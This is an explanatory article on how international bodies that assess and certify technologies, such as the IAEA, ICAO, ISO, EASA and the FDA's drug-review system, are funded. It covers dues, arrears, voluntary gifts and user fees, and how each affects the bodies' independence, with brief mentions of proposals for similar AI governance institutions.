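# Funding and independence of international bodies that assess and certify technologies

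## What these bodies do and what independence means

International bodies that assess and certify technologies check machines, materials and rules for people who cannot do so themselves. For example, a passenger boarding a foreign aircraft cannot examine its design, and a government cannot find out without spying whether a neighbour's enriched uranium is still in store. States have set up some of these bodies by treaty, while others are public agencies, private associations or firms. Most are funded by the states or companies they judge, so anyone who relies on their findings has reason to ask how much influence the funders have.

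### Five kinds of body

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects states. Its Statute, in force since July 1957 and available in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), gives it two aims: to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. Its best-known work is safeguards, the inspections and accounting it uses to verify that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 2025 its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

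The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montreal with 193 member states, audits how states regulate civil aviation. National and regional authorities, rather than ICAO, certify aircraft. Under Article 31 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, the state that registers an aircraft issues its certificate of airworthiness or validates one issued elsewhere. Article 33 requires other states to recognise that certificate if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. The treaty's text is available on PacLII, an online law library for the Pacific islands.

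ICAO therefore sets minimum standards and audits the authorities that apply them. The audits examine a government's legislation, resources and capacity for oversight and, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, "do not cover airlines, airports or other industry operators". A state that finds even a minimum standard impracticable may depart from it under Article 38, provided it notifies ICAO, which then tells the other members.

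The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private association of national standards bodies based in Geneva, writes standards, which are technical requirements that a product, company or state can be checked against. Its best-known standards include ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management. ISO does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification, although companies often advertise themselves as "ISO certified". According to Wikipedia's *International Organization for Standardization*, its income comes from members' subscriptions and the sale of standards, and outside organisations help by managing projects or lending experts.

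Other organisations certify technologies, which means they formally state, as outside bodies, that something meets a standard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has certified new aircraft types for the EU and some neighbouring countries since 2003. For many other products, including medical devices, EU law assigns certification to notified bodies. These are mostly private firms that a member state has designated, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays it.

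The US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress by writing reports on new technologies, until Congress stopped its funding in 1995. Its reports were not binding, and it had no power over companies or states.

### One aircraft, from standard to sanction

Suppose a European company has designed a new business jet. ICAO has already set international minimum standards, and the EU has set its own safety and environmental requirements. The EU requirements in force on the day the company applies become the project's starting point, which EASA's *Aircraft certification* calls the certification basis. The company then proposes a programme for demonstrating compliance with each requirement, and needs EASA to accept it.

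Testing is the next and longest phase, and the company does most of it. It runs the analyses, simulations and flight tests, as well as ground tests for structural fatigue and bird strikes, so much of the evidence on which EASA bases its decision comes from the applicant. EASA's experts read documents in Cologne and watch some of the tests, examining the results more closely where the risk is higher. A project for a large aircraft has five years, with extensions if necessary.

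If the evidence satisfies EASA, the agency issues a type certificate for the design. To fly, each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, as the textbook *Airworthiness* explains, and the state where the aircraft is registered issues it. Foreign regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration validate EASA's type certificate in parallel, under agreements between governments.

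Surveillance continues for as long as the type is in service. According to *Certification by EASA*, the agency can issue airworthiness directives, which are orders to correct an unsafe condition. If correction fails, the authority that granted a certificate can suspend or withdraw it. Other states can also refuse to recognise a certificate that falls short of ICAO's minimum, since Article 33 does not oblige them to accept it. ICAO's members can do little to a negligent state through ICAO itself. ICAO lists two measures, both part of its dispute settlement procedure. Members may suspend a defaulting state's voting power, and they must close their airspace to an airline that the Council has found in breach of a final decision.

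EASA, a public authority with powers under EU law, needs no outside certificate of its competence to certify aircraft. A private certifier has no such standing, and customers may well wonder how it will behave when the organisation it audits is also paying it. NABCB's *Guidance on selection of CB* (2018), a leaflet from India's accreditation board for certifiers, raises this concern. The board's answer is accreditation, a formal finding that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial enough to do its work. The board calls this the only objective way to tell certifiers apart, though as an accreditation board it has an obvious interest in saying so.

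Accreditation is also optional in many fields. ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves the choice to the certifier. Certifiers may seek it for commercial reasons. In a 2022 brochure from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, a lead auditor at one certification firm describes accreditation as a foundational step into overseas markets. National accreditation bodies evaluate one another, with no higher inspector above them. IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* presents this peer evaluation as the source of confidence in the system. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has been the single international authority over this network, according to BIPM's *Global ACI*.

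The table shows who mainly pays at each link, for the jet and for a company that wants a certificate to an ISO standard.

| Link | New aircraft type in the EU | Certificate to an ISO standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | States, through dues to ICAO and public budgets | ISO's members, buyers of standards, employers who lend experts |
| Check on the certifier | States, which fund ICAO's audits of national oversight | The certifier, through fees to its accreditation body |
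| Testing or audit | The manufacturer | The company that wants the certificate |
| Certification | The manufacturer, through fees to EASA | The same company, through fees to the certifier |
| Surveillance | The manufacturer, through yearly fees to EASA | The same company, through repeat audits |
| Sanction | Public authorities | The certifier, which loses a client's fees if it withdraws a certificate |

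In 2009 EASA charged a flat €1.06 million to certify an aeroplane of between 5.7 and 22 tonnes, and then €17,000 a year if the design came from the EU, according to AIN's *How Much for an Aircraft Type Certificate?* (2009). Those fees are out of date, and EASA has since referred applicants to the tables in a 2019 EU regulation.

In both columns, the party being assessed pays for testing, certification and surveillance, but only in one can it choose its assessor. The jet's manufacturer pays a user fee to the public authority that reviews its product, and it cannot choose a more lenient agency within the EU. A company that wants an ISO 9001 certificate can choose its certifier, and ISO advises it to evaluate several first. This arrangement, in which the company both chooses and pays its assessor, is called issuer-pays. It makes a certifier depend on keeping each client, whereas an authority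 funded by user fees may depend on the industry as a whole.

### Four parts of independence

Independence has four parts: secure funding, control over leaders and staff, access to evidence, and freedom to publish findings. A body can be strong in one and weak in another. The IAEA's Statute has rules on all four, but in each case the rules also allow states some influence.

The Board of Governors, a committee of member states, divides the agency's administrative costs, including safeguards, among all members, using a scale that follows United Nations principles. Members are obliged to pay these assessed contributions every year, which should make them steadier than voluntary contributions, which a donor can stop at will. But the Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the size of the budget, and the General Conference, where every member has one vote, needs the same majority for financial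 decisions. A minority of a little over a third can therefore block an increase. The obligation to pay also does not guarantee that members pay on time.

Agency officials may not seek or receive instructions from anyone outside the agency, and each member promises not to try to influence them. Recruitment puts competence and integrity first. But the Board appoints the Director General to a four-year term, with the General Conference's approval, and the same article places the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board. A Director General who wants a second term therefore needs the support of governments whose nuclear programmes the agency inspects.

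The written rules and actual practice differ most on access. Where safeguards apply, the Statute entitles inspectors to "access at all times to all places and data" that they need for their accounting, and to the people who handle the material. The state may send escorts, who must not delay the inspectors. In June 2025, after Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The Director General replied in a statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025) that national law could not create obligations for the agency and that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force.

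The legal argument did not get inspectors into the sites. A year later they could still carry out field verification only at the Bushehr power plant, and the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. This account comes from the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the Board by governments critical of Iran. Iran prevented verification by refusing inspectors entry and did not need to interfere with the agency's budget or staff.

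An inspector who discovers non-compliance must report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The governments on the Board then vote on whether non-compliance has occurred. If they find that it has, the Board must inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

ICAO publishes aggregated results of its safety audits but shares the results of its security audits only with member states, in confidence. This is sensible, since a list of badly guarded airports would help an attacker, but it also means that passengers cannot use those results to press a government to improve. Secrecy of this sort is not in itself a sign of weak independence. It matters more who decides what stays secret and whether the body under examination has a say.

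### Pressure from states, pressure from companies

States and companies can press a body to soften its findings in different ways. A state can pay its dues late, attach conditions to a gift, campaign over an appointment or keep inspectors out. A company, which has no vote in a treaty organisation, can take its business to another certifier where the rules allow, lend the experts who draft a standard, or be slow to hand over test data. The two kinds of pressure often combine, because governments defend their own manufacturers and airlines.

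Rules that guard against one source of pressure can fail to address the other. The Chicago Convention bars anyone with a financial interest in an international airline from representing a state on ICAO's Council, its governing body. It also bars Council members from voting on disputes to which they are parties. Neither rule prevents a government from using its seat to protect a national airline on other matters.

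A body is captured when it has come to serve those it oversees, or one powerful sponsor, instead of its mandate. Unlike pressure, capture lasts and may need no threats. Staff who depend on an industry for evidence, and perhaps for their next job, can come to share its view of what is reasonable without anyone pressuring them.

The founding treaties contain some of the conditions for capture. The IAEA has to promote atomic energy as well as police it, and ICAO's aims include fostering the development of air transport. The IAEA's outgoing Board reserves seats on the next one for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and ICAO's Assembly must give adequate representation on the Council to the states of chief importance in air transport. There was a case for this, since a nuclear agency without the nuclear powers would have had little to inspect and little money. But it also gives some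 of the states with the most to lose from a body's findings a role in governing it.

None of that proves capture, which is hard to prove. A certifier that passes nearly every product may be lax, or its applicants may have learned to fix faults before they apply. Formal guarantees are also poor evidence of independence, as the inspectors' right of access in Iran shows. Cases where a finding was unwelcome to someone with power over the body are a better test of any safeguard. They show whether the body released the finding unaltered, whether it kept its funding and staff, and whether anyone acted on the finding.

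The same test now matters for artificial intelligence, because people in one country can use, or be harmed by, systems that a company built in another, beyond the reach of their own regulators. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) takes ICAO and the IAEA as precedents for an organisation that would set AI safety standards and might monitor compliance. Microsoft, one of the companies that such a body would have to judge, also draws lessons for AI from both agencies in *Global Governance* (2024). *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions of various kinds.

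## Money from member states: dues, arrears and voluntary gifts

At treaty bodies such as the IAEA and ICAO, a formula fixes what each government owes, so inspectors do not have to negotiate over money with a state they are about to visit. Many governments still pay late. By June 2026, unpaid dues had left the IAEA with only enough cash to operate until mid-August.

### How the IAEA divides its bill

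The IAEA's members are due to contribute just under €439 million in total for 2026. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) derives each state's share from the scale that the UN General Assembly sets for the UN budget. That scale mainly reflects national income. The two organisations have slightly different members, so the UN percentages for IAEA members add up to 99.965% and need a small correction.

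The correction leaves out both ends of the scale. The largest payer, the United States, has a UN share of 22% but a fixed base rate of 25% at the IAEA. The 21 smallest payers keep their UN rate of 0.001% each. Together these 22 states cover 25.021% of the bill, which leaves 74.979% for everyone in between. The UN shares of the states in between add up to 77.944%, so each of them multiplies its UN share by the same coefficient:

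74.979 ÷ 77.944 = 0.96196

Most members therefore have a base rate almost 4% below their UN share. The United States covers the difference through three extra percentage points on its own share.

The agency next splits the bill into about €172.4 million for safeguards and about €266.6 million for everything else, from reactor safety to management. Every state owes its base rate on the second part, but some owe less than that on safeguards because members agreed decades ago to "shield" poorer countries from part of the cost of inspections.

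That relief has been shrinking since 2006. Members sorted the shielded states into four categories, whose payments rise to the full base rate over 7, 12, 17 or 25 years. Only states in the 25-year category still get a discount, and in 2026 they pay 88% of their base rate for safeguards. The discount should end in 2032, judging by when the 12-year and 17-year periods ended. A group of 32 "unshielded" states pays extra to make up the difference.

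Take a state with 1% of the UN scale. Its base rate is 0.96196%, and its dues for 2026 work out as follows.

| | At the full base rate | Bearing 88% of its safeguards share |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except safeguards | €2.56m | €2.56m |
| Safeguards | €1.66m | €1.46m |
| Total | €4.22m | €4.02m |

The relief saves this state about €200,000 a year. A state at the bottom of the scale, 0.001%, owes less than €4,400, while the United States owes about €110 million at its base rate, before any extra for safeguards. Part of every bill is in dollars, and the budget total is calculated at one dollar to one euro, so its real value changes with the exchange rate.

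This calculation does not depend on how many reactors or enrichment plants a state has, or on whether its conduct makes more inspections necessary. All members share the cost of a difficult case. This helps independence, because no state can complain that it is paying for its own investigation.

### Formulas that follow the industry

Other treaty bodies charge by activity. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, bases most of a member's dues on the tonnage of the ships that fly its flag. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run large registers for foreign shipowners, so they rank among its biggest payers, ahead of much richer countries. The World Trade Organization uses each member's share of international trade. ICAO bases three-quarters of a state's share on its capacity to pay and one-quarter on its weight in civil aviation, measured by the carrying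 capacity that the state's airlines offer.

Basing dues on each state's activity in an industry makes sense for a technical body, because the states that gain most from the industry then pay most to oversee it. But it also changes which states can do damage by not paying. At the IMO, they include states that compete to register ships and so have a commercial reason to dislike expensive rules. When dues are based on national income, the largest economies hold that power, whatever their stake in the industry.

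The United States and China together account for 45% of the IAEA's dues, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a September 2026 column in The Korea Times. That share of the 2026 bill is about €198 million. An estimate based on UN rates gives a similar share. GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026) reports that the two countries account for 42% of the UN's regular budget, with China at about 20%. Applying the IAEA's coefficient gives China a base rate of roughly 19%, and adding the American 25% brings the total to 44%.

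### A budget that stands still

Member states agree on the total budget before dividing it among themselves. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. The agency bills members about €3 million less than this because it has some other income. Keeping a budget at the same sum while prices rise is called zero nominal growth. Members did not accept the original proposal of zero real growth, which would have compensated for inflation.

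The plan assumed that prices would rise by 3.8% a year. To keep up, the budget would have had to reach €458.9 million in 2026 and €476.3 million in 2027. The freeze therefore reduces purchasing power by €16.8 million in the first year and €34.2 million in the second, for a total of €51.0 million, the figure the agency gives. The second year's loss is about twice the first because the first year's gap carries over. By comparison, the agency had found savings of €4.4 million over the two years.

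Its workload has meanwhile grown. Twenty countries joined in ten years, bringing membership to 180, and the agency applies safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material.

Limits on budget growth predate the present crisis. According to the Korea Times column, the main Western contributors have consulted since the 1960s, through the Geneva Group, about how to restrain the cost of international organisations. In the 1980s they began to insist on zero real growth across the UN system, and later on zero nominal growth. The column objects that the rule took no account of what each agency does. Its writers are not neutral, since one of them was chief of staff to two of the IAEA's Directors General, but the objection is fair because an agency with binding inspection agreements cannot stop inspecting a country as easily as another agency might cancel a conference.

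Budget restraint has some merit, because governments have their own deficits and a freeze forces an organisation to look for savings that it might otherwise never find. Members have also made exceptions, such as a revised IAEA budget for 2023 that offset part of that year's high inflation. Still, even governments that vote for the freeze doubt that it can last. The European Union supported the frozen budget for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus", but its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) warns that repeated freezes are cuts in real terms and "will not be sustainable over time" without harm to the agency's programmes.

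### Running out of cash

Dues to the IAEA are payable on the first day of the year, or 30 days after the Director General requests them if that is later. The agency urges members to state by 1 January when they intend to pay, so that it can forecast its cash. Many pay much later. The IAEA ran short of cash in 2023 and recovered in 2024 after members responded to an appeal, but by November 2025 it was short again. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) cites the Director General's warning of a "serious liquidity situation" and notes that every EU member had paid in full.

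In May 2026 the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026) put total outstanding contributions to the regular budget at €124.2 million and called the increase unprecedented. The statement describes this as nearly a third of the 2025 assessment, but it is closer to 28% of the €442.1 million budget. Bad management does not seem to be the cause, since the external auditor, India's Comptroller and Auditor General, had given the accounts a clean opinion and the agency had used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025. The agency was carrying out the programme its members had approved without having received all the money for it.

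The warning about mid-August came at the Board's meeting in June. More than half of the members had still not paid for the year, including some with the largest dues, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). How much each debtor owes matters far more than the number of debtors, since the agency would lose only about €92,000 if the 21 smallest payers all defaulted. According to the Korea Times column, the United States and China are to blame because both have increasingly failed to pay on time.

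The United States pays late partly for domestic reasons. Its fiscal year begins in October, and since the 1980s it has paid many international dues late in the calendar year. More recently it has also cut the money available. According to a State Department notice to Congress, the account for dues to international organisations started fiscal 2025 with $1.58 billion. Congress took back $201.8 million, and the administration withheld another $521 million that it had asked Congress to cancel. That left about $854 million, or 54% of the original sum.

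US core funding for international organisations, most of it dues, fell from $4.0 billion for 74 organisations in 2024 to an estimated $1.5 billion for 31 in 2025, according to the Center for Global Development. For 2026 the administration requested $1.0 billion for 25 organisations, and more might be added after a review.

Cuts this broad suggest a general policy rather than an attempt to punish the IAEA for a finding. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) noted that the State Department itself had described the two agencies then facing limits as advancing American security. The column in The Korea Times is harsher and calls the two big payers' delays "bullying behaviour" that could influence the agency's priorities, though it gives no example of a finding that changed. Still, a Director General waiting for a government's late payment has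 a reason to avoid annoying that government, whatever it intended.

The IAEA's General Conference met from 14 to 18 September 2026 and did not agree on any of its five traditional resolutions, which guide the agency's work on safeguards, safety, security and technical cooperation. Russia's state news agency, РИА Новости, reported this in *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), relying on the Russian mission in Vienna. The failure to agree concerned the agency's priorities and did not in itself change what members owe.

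The agency kept operating after August. In November it opened a safeguards symposium in Vienna with around 1,000 participants, Xinhua reported. But this does not mean that the largest payers had cleared their debts.

A bigger cash reserve would help the IAEA a little. The secretariat wants to raise the Working Capital Fund, which is made up of advances from members, to one-twelfth of the regular budget. That would be about €37 million, or one month's spending, which is less than a third of the €124.2 million outstanding in May. The EU supports the increase, but members will not discuss the details until 2027.

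### Why late payment goes unpunished

The only penalty for debt in the IAEA's Statute is loss of the vote. It applies once a member's arrears, the dues left unpaid from earlier years, equal or exceed what it owed for the preceding two years. The General Conference can waive the penalty if the member fell behind for reasons beyond its control.

This threshold is generous. The state in the example above owes €4.22 million a year, so it keeps its vote until it is about €8.4 million behind. It could pay every bill eleven months late and stay well below that limit, although the agency would be without the money for most of each year. A government could even withhold almost two years' dues permanently and keep its vote, as long as it paid later bills on time. For a member that owes 25% of total dues, two years' dues are about €220 million, half of what the agency bills all its members in a year.

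According to the Korea Times column, the penalty has so far deterred prolonged default. That is compatible with the present crisis, because the penalty applies only to states that stop paying, not to those that pay late. The agency publishes what each state owes every September in the Director General's report to the General Conference (e.g. IAEA, 2024). This publicity may embarrass a small debtor, but it is unlikely to trouble a large one whose legislature is proud of cutting the funding.

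Loss of the vote is also a weak threat to a state that has other sources of influence. The United States has one vote among 180 in the General Conference. It gets more influence from its money, intelligence and technical expertise, which the penalty does not affect.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies that states have destroyed their chemical weapons, ran short of money when the United States, a large contributor, fell behind on its dues. In October 2026 the United States had paid about 20% of its dues for the year, according to ПРАЙМ's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian agency's summary of a *Washington Post* report. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that by late November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million. The Director-General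 told staff that operations would pause in December. Work to destroy banned munitions in Syria might have to pause as well.

The OPCW depends heavily on the United States, whose share of dues has been 22%, or about €18 million of the current budget. If four-fifths of that was still unpaid, the United States accounted for nearly €15 million of a gap of about €21 million. The shortfall interrupted the OPCW's work without anyone having to challenge its findings or replace its leaders.

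The UN itself has the same problem on a larger scale. The Secretary-General attributes its shortfalls since at least 2019 to late payment and non-payment, particularly by the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly revised its financial regulations to ease the shortage temporarily. In August the US administration told Congress that it planned to pay part of its debt, about one-sixth according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026).

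### How ICAO compares

ICAO also depends mainly on dues. Its Assembly approves a budget in Canadian dollars for three years at a time, currently 2026 to 2028. This lets managers plan further ahead than the IAEA's yearly appropriations do, but it also commits them to sums that members set before knowing how fast prices would rise.

Article 62 of the Chicago Convention allows the Assembly to suspend the vote of a state that fails to pay "within a reasonable period". The Assembly could therefore act against chronic lateness much sooner than the IAEA can under its two-year rule. But the IAEA's rule applies without a vote, while someone has to propose a suspension under Article 62, and governments are reluctant to vote to punish one another, especially when the debtor is a major aviation power.

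ICAO can supplement its dues by selling publications, training and other services, much as ISO sells its standards. The IAEA's inspectors have nothing similar to sell. States can also give ICAO extra money, including through a voluntary Strategic Fund. Sales make a body less dependent on governments but give it a reason to please its customers. Voluntary gifts let donors influence the body in ways that a dues formula was supposed to prevent.

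### What gifts pay for

The IAEA's plans for 2026 go well beyond its regular budget.

| Source | Amount for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular budget | €442.1m |
| Technical cooperation programme | €129.1m |
| Planned activities without funding | €187.6m |
| Total | €758.9m |

A quarter of the €759 million total is for activities for which the agency still hopes to find donors, so not all of it is income. Technical cooperation, which helps countries use nuclear science in medicine, farming and energy, relies largely on a fund of voluntary contributions from members.

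Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained in July that the agency spends most of its regular budget on safeguards and leaves technical cooperation dependent on voluntary gifts. Nuclear verification takes 39% of the operational regular budget, so the first claim is wrong, but the second is largely right. Iran is under intense inspection and has its own motives for complaining, but many developing countries joined the agency for its technical help and can see that inspections have firmer funding.

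Nuclear security, the protection of material and plants against theft and sabotage, also lacks reliable funding. The EU told the agency's budget committee in May 2026 that this work remained "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding", and noted that it had said so before. Guarding material is a permanent task, so it needs money every year.

Even inspections have needed voluntary gifts. After the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, Yukiya Amano, then Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimated that the extra monitoring would cost $10.6 million a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Some members of the US Congress wanted to block American money for it. The sum was tiny by the standards of national budgets, but because it fell outside the ordinary dues, opponents of the agreement could attack its verification through an appropriations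 bill.

Gifts also bring costs. An organisation has to administer them, report on them and provide offices for the people they pay for, so it charges donors a percentage for support. At the IAEA these charges have not been covering the related spending, and the European Union has called for the two to match. Governments also give by lending the agency experts whom they continue to pay.

Governments differ in how much of their funding for the UN system is voluntary. The United States paid $3.2 billion in dues in 2024 and $11 billion in voluntary contributions, as Schaefer (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. China paid $2.2 billion in dues and $265 million in voluntary contributions. More than three-quarters of the American money was voluntary, compared with about a tenth of the Chinese money. Both countries can gain some power over the organisations they fund by paying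 dues late, but only the United States could withdraw such a large sum without breaking an obligation.

### The WHO's attempt to raise dues

The World Health Organization (WHO) has come to depend more on voluntary gifts than the nuclear and aviation agencies have. Dues supplied most of its money in its early decades, but less than a fifth by 2020. Nearly all the rest was voluntary, and donors had tied most of it to particular diseases or programmes. Polio eradication was well funded for years, while work less popular with donors, such as preparing for emergencies, had to compete for what remained.

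In May 2022, after the Covid-19 pandemic, the WHO's members set a goal of raising dues in stages to half of its 2022–23 core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved 20% increases in 2023 and 2025.

The United States, the WHO's largest payer, announced its withdrawal in January 2025 and left a year later. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. Higher dues make an organisation less dependent on donors' preferences, but they don't protect it from losing a member that pays a large share, and they make that loss more expensive for the remaining members.

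### Limiting the influence of donors

It is hard to prove that earmarked gifts, which donors tie to a purpose, change what an organisation does. In *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), the political scientist Erin Graham traces how UN funding rules loosened over several decades until individual donors could set their own conditions. Graham argues that decisions members used to make together moved into agreements between single donors and UN staff. This is good evidence about who decides but weaker evidence about results, because a donor may pay for something that most members wanted anyway, and nobody can observe the budget they would have agreed on without the gift.

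When a voluntary gift pays an inspecting or certifying body to scrutinize one country more closely, or to study one company's product, the result can look bought even if the work is sound. According to the Korea Times column, such gifts can dilute the "neutral international character" of the IAEA's work. Gifts for training or laboratory equipment do little harm, even if they also suit the donor.

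The legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas has proposed rules to reduce this risk, including requiring several donors for each project and capping the share that any one donor may provide. With a cap of 25%, a project would need at least four donors, and if one left, at least three-quarters of the money would remain.

A cap on each donor's share can also shrink the work. Suppose the IAEA needed $10.6 million for extra monitoring, and the United States offered $8 million while several other states offered $2.6 million between them. If no donor could give more than 25% of the total, the other states' $2.6 million would have to make up at least 75% of it. The project could then be no larger than about $3.5 million, and the agency would have to turn down more than $7 million of the American offer. A cap is easiest to defend for work that leads to a judgement on a state or company, where the appearance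 of influence does the most damage. It is harder to defend for a new laboratory, where it may only reduce the laboratory's size.

A cap on each project would not limit a donor's weight in the organisation as a whole either. A government could pay a quarter of the cost of every project without breaking any rule, and the agency would still find it very hard to refuse. An overall limit on each donor would solve this, but it would also force the agency to reject money just when dues are late.

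Defenders of voluntary money say it pays for work that dues would not, and the history of the IAEA partly supports them. According to The Korea Times column, some governments held down the regular budget and then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. The work got done, but those governments had helped create the shortage that their gifts relieved, and they gained more say over what the agency did than the dues formula would have given them.

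If members had to cover the €187.6 million of unfunded activities for 2026 through dues, their joint bill would rise by 43%. The state in the earlier example would owe €6.03 million instead of €4.22 million, and the United States would owe about €47 million more. Members who would not pay 3.8% more to keep up with inflation are unlikely to agree to that, so without gifts much of this work would probably not happen.

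## Public certifiers paid by the industry they certify

Governments that refuse to raise their own dues can sometimes have industry pay instead. The IAEA has no applicants to charge, but an authority that decides whether a drug or an aircraft may be sold can require a user fee from every company that applies. American drug makers now cover more than three-quarters of the cost of reviewing new drugs through such fees. Much of the argument about user fees is about what the companies get in return.

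### How the American drug fees work

In the late 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 29 months to approve a new drug. Patient advocates argued that patients could die waiting, and manufacturers complained that the delay made research harder to pay for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017). Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, which let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In exchange, the FDA promised faster decisions.

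Industry fees covered 7% of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews in fiscal 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). By fiscal 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

A company that applies to the FDA with clinical data in fiscal 2027 pays $4,600,753, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The fee is due on submission, so the amount does not depend on the verdict. In the first round of review, the FDA approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard applications filed in fiscal 2024, according to its preliminary figures.

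Application fees bring in a fifth of the planned revenue, and the rest comes from a yearly charge on approved drugs. A formula in the law fixes the total the FDA should collect, $1.479 billion for fiscal 2025, and the agency sets its fees to reach that total. Approving another drug therefore mainly lowers the charge on other drugs instead of raising the agency's revenue. The FDA also pools the money, so a company's fee does not pay for its own review.

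Congress wanted the fees drug companies pay the FDA to add to public money, not replace it. The FDA may collect them only if it also spends at least as much tax money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In fiscal 2025 that minimum was $288 million, and the agency spent $399 million. But the rule sets no limit on the industry's share. If public spending had fallen to the minimum while total spending stayed the same, companies would have paid for 84% of the work.

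### What the industry negotiates

The FDA's authority to collect the fees expires every five years, next on 30 September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate performance goals, which are mainly deadlines. For most of the time since 1997, the FDA has promised to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months, and it has worked to a six-month deadline for priority drugs. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged, and lawmakers often treat the renewal as a bill that has to pass.

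The terms for fiscal 2028 to 2032 took 127 negotiating sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. Consumer groups had much less influence. When they met the FDA in April 2026, at its sixth consultation meeting with outside groups, officials gave them an overview of an agreement already in draft. The FDA's minutes (2026) record the groups' concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data.

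The industry can also change the fees it pays. The FDA wanted companies to run more early trials in the United States and proposed a $10 million penalty for testing a drug in humans for the first time abroad. Companies apparently got the FDA to replace this with a $2 million discount for testing at home, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). By August the proposal was to halve the application fee for companies that run at least one early trial in the country, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). This would save an applicant $2.3 million at current rates, but Congress would still have to enact the change.

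Some changes the companies want could make reviews more careful. The draft would let the FDA extend a deadline once, by three months, while a company responds to faults inspectors found in its factory. Now, such faults can lead to a refusal and another full round of review.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) takes the fees American drug companies pay for review as a model for AI. It argues that AI companies should pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator or influencing the result. The American system stops drug companies from choosing their reviewer, but it also lets them help write the reviewer's timetable. Anyone copying the system would have to decide whether to keep that arrangement.

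### Approvals just before the deadline

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues argued in March 2008 that the FDA's review deadlines were making drugs less safe. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures that July. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, or left the market for safety reasons. The same happened to 5% of 226 other drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

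Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed cases can change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. The agency rejected the whole idea, and Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

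In a later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) examined 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated, for each month of the review, the chance that a drug still waiting would be approved. For priority drugs under a six-month deadline, this chance was eight times as high in month six as in month four, then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. Before the deadlines existed, the chance of approval in month six had been relatively low.

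They next examined the safety records of drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, adjusting for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Safety alerts were also more common. Evidence from advisory committees led the researchers to suspect that reviewers had cut short the final stage, when they settle the label and plan how to manage known risks.

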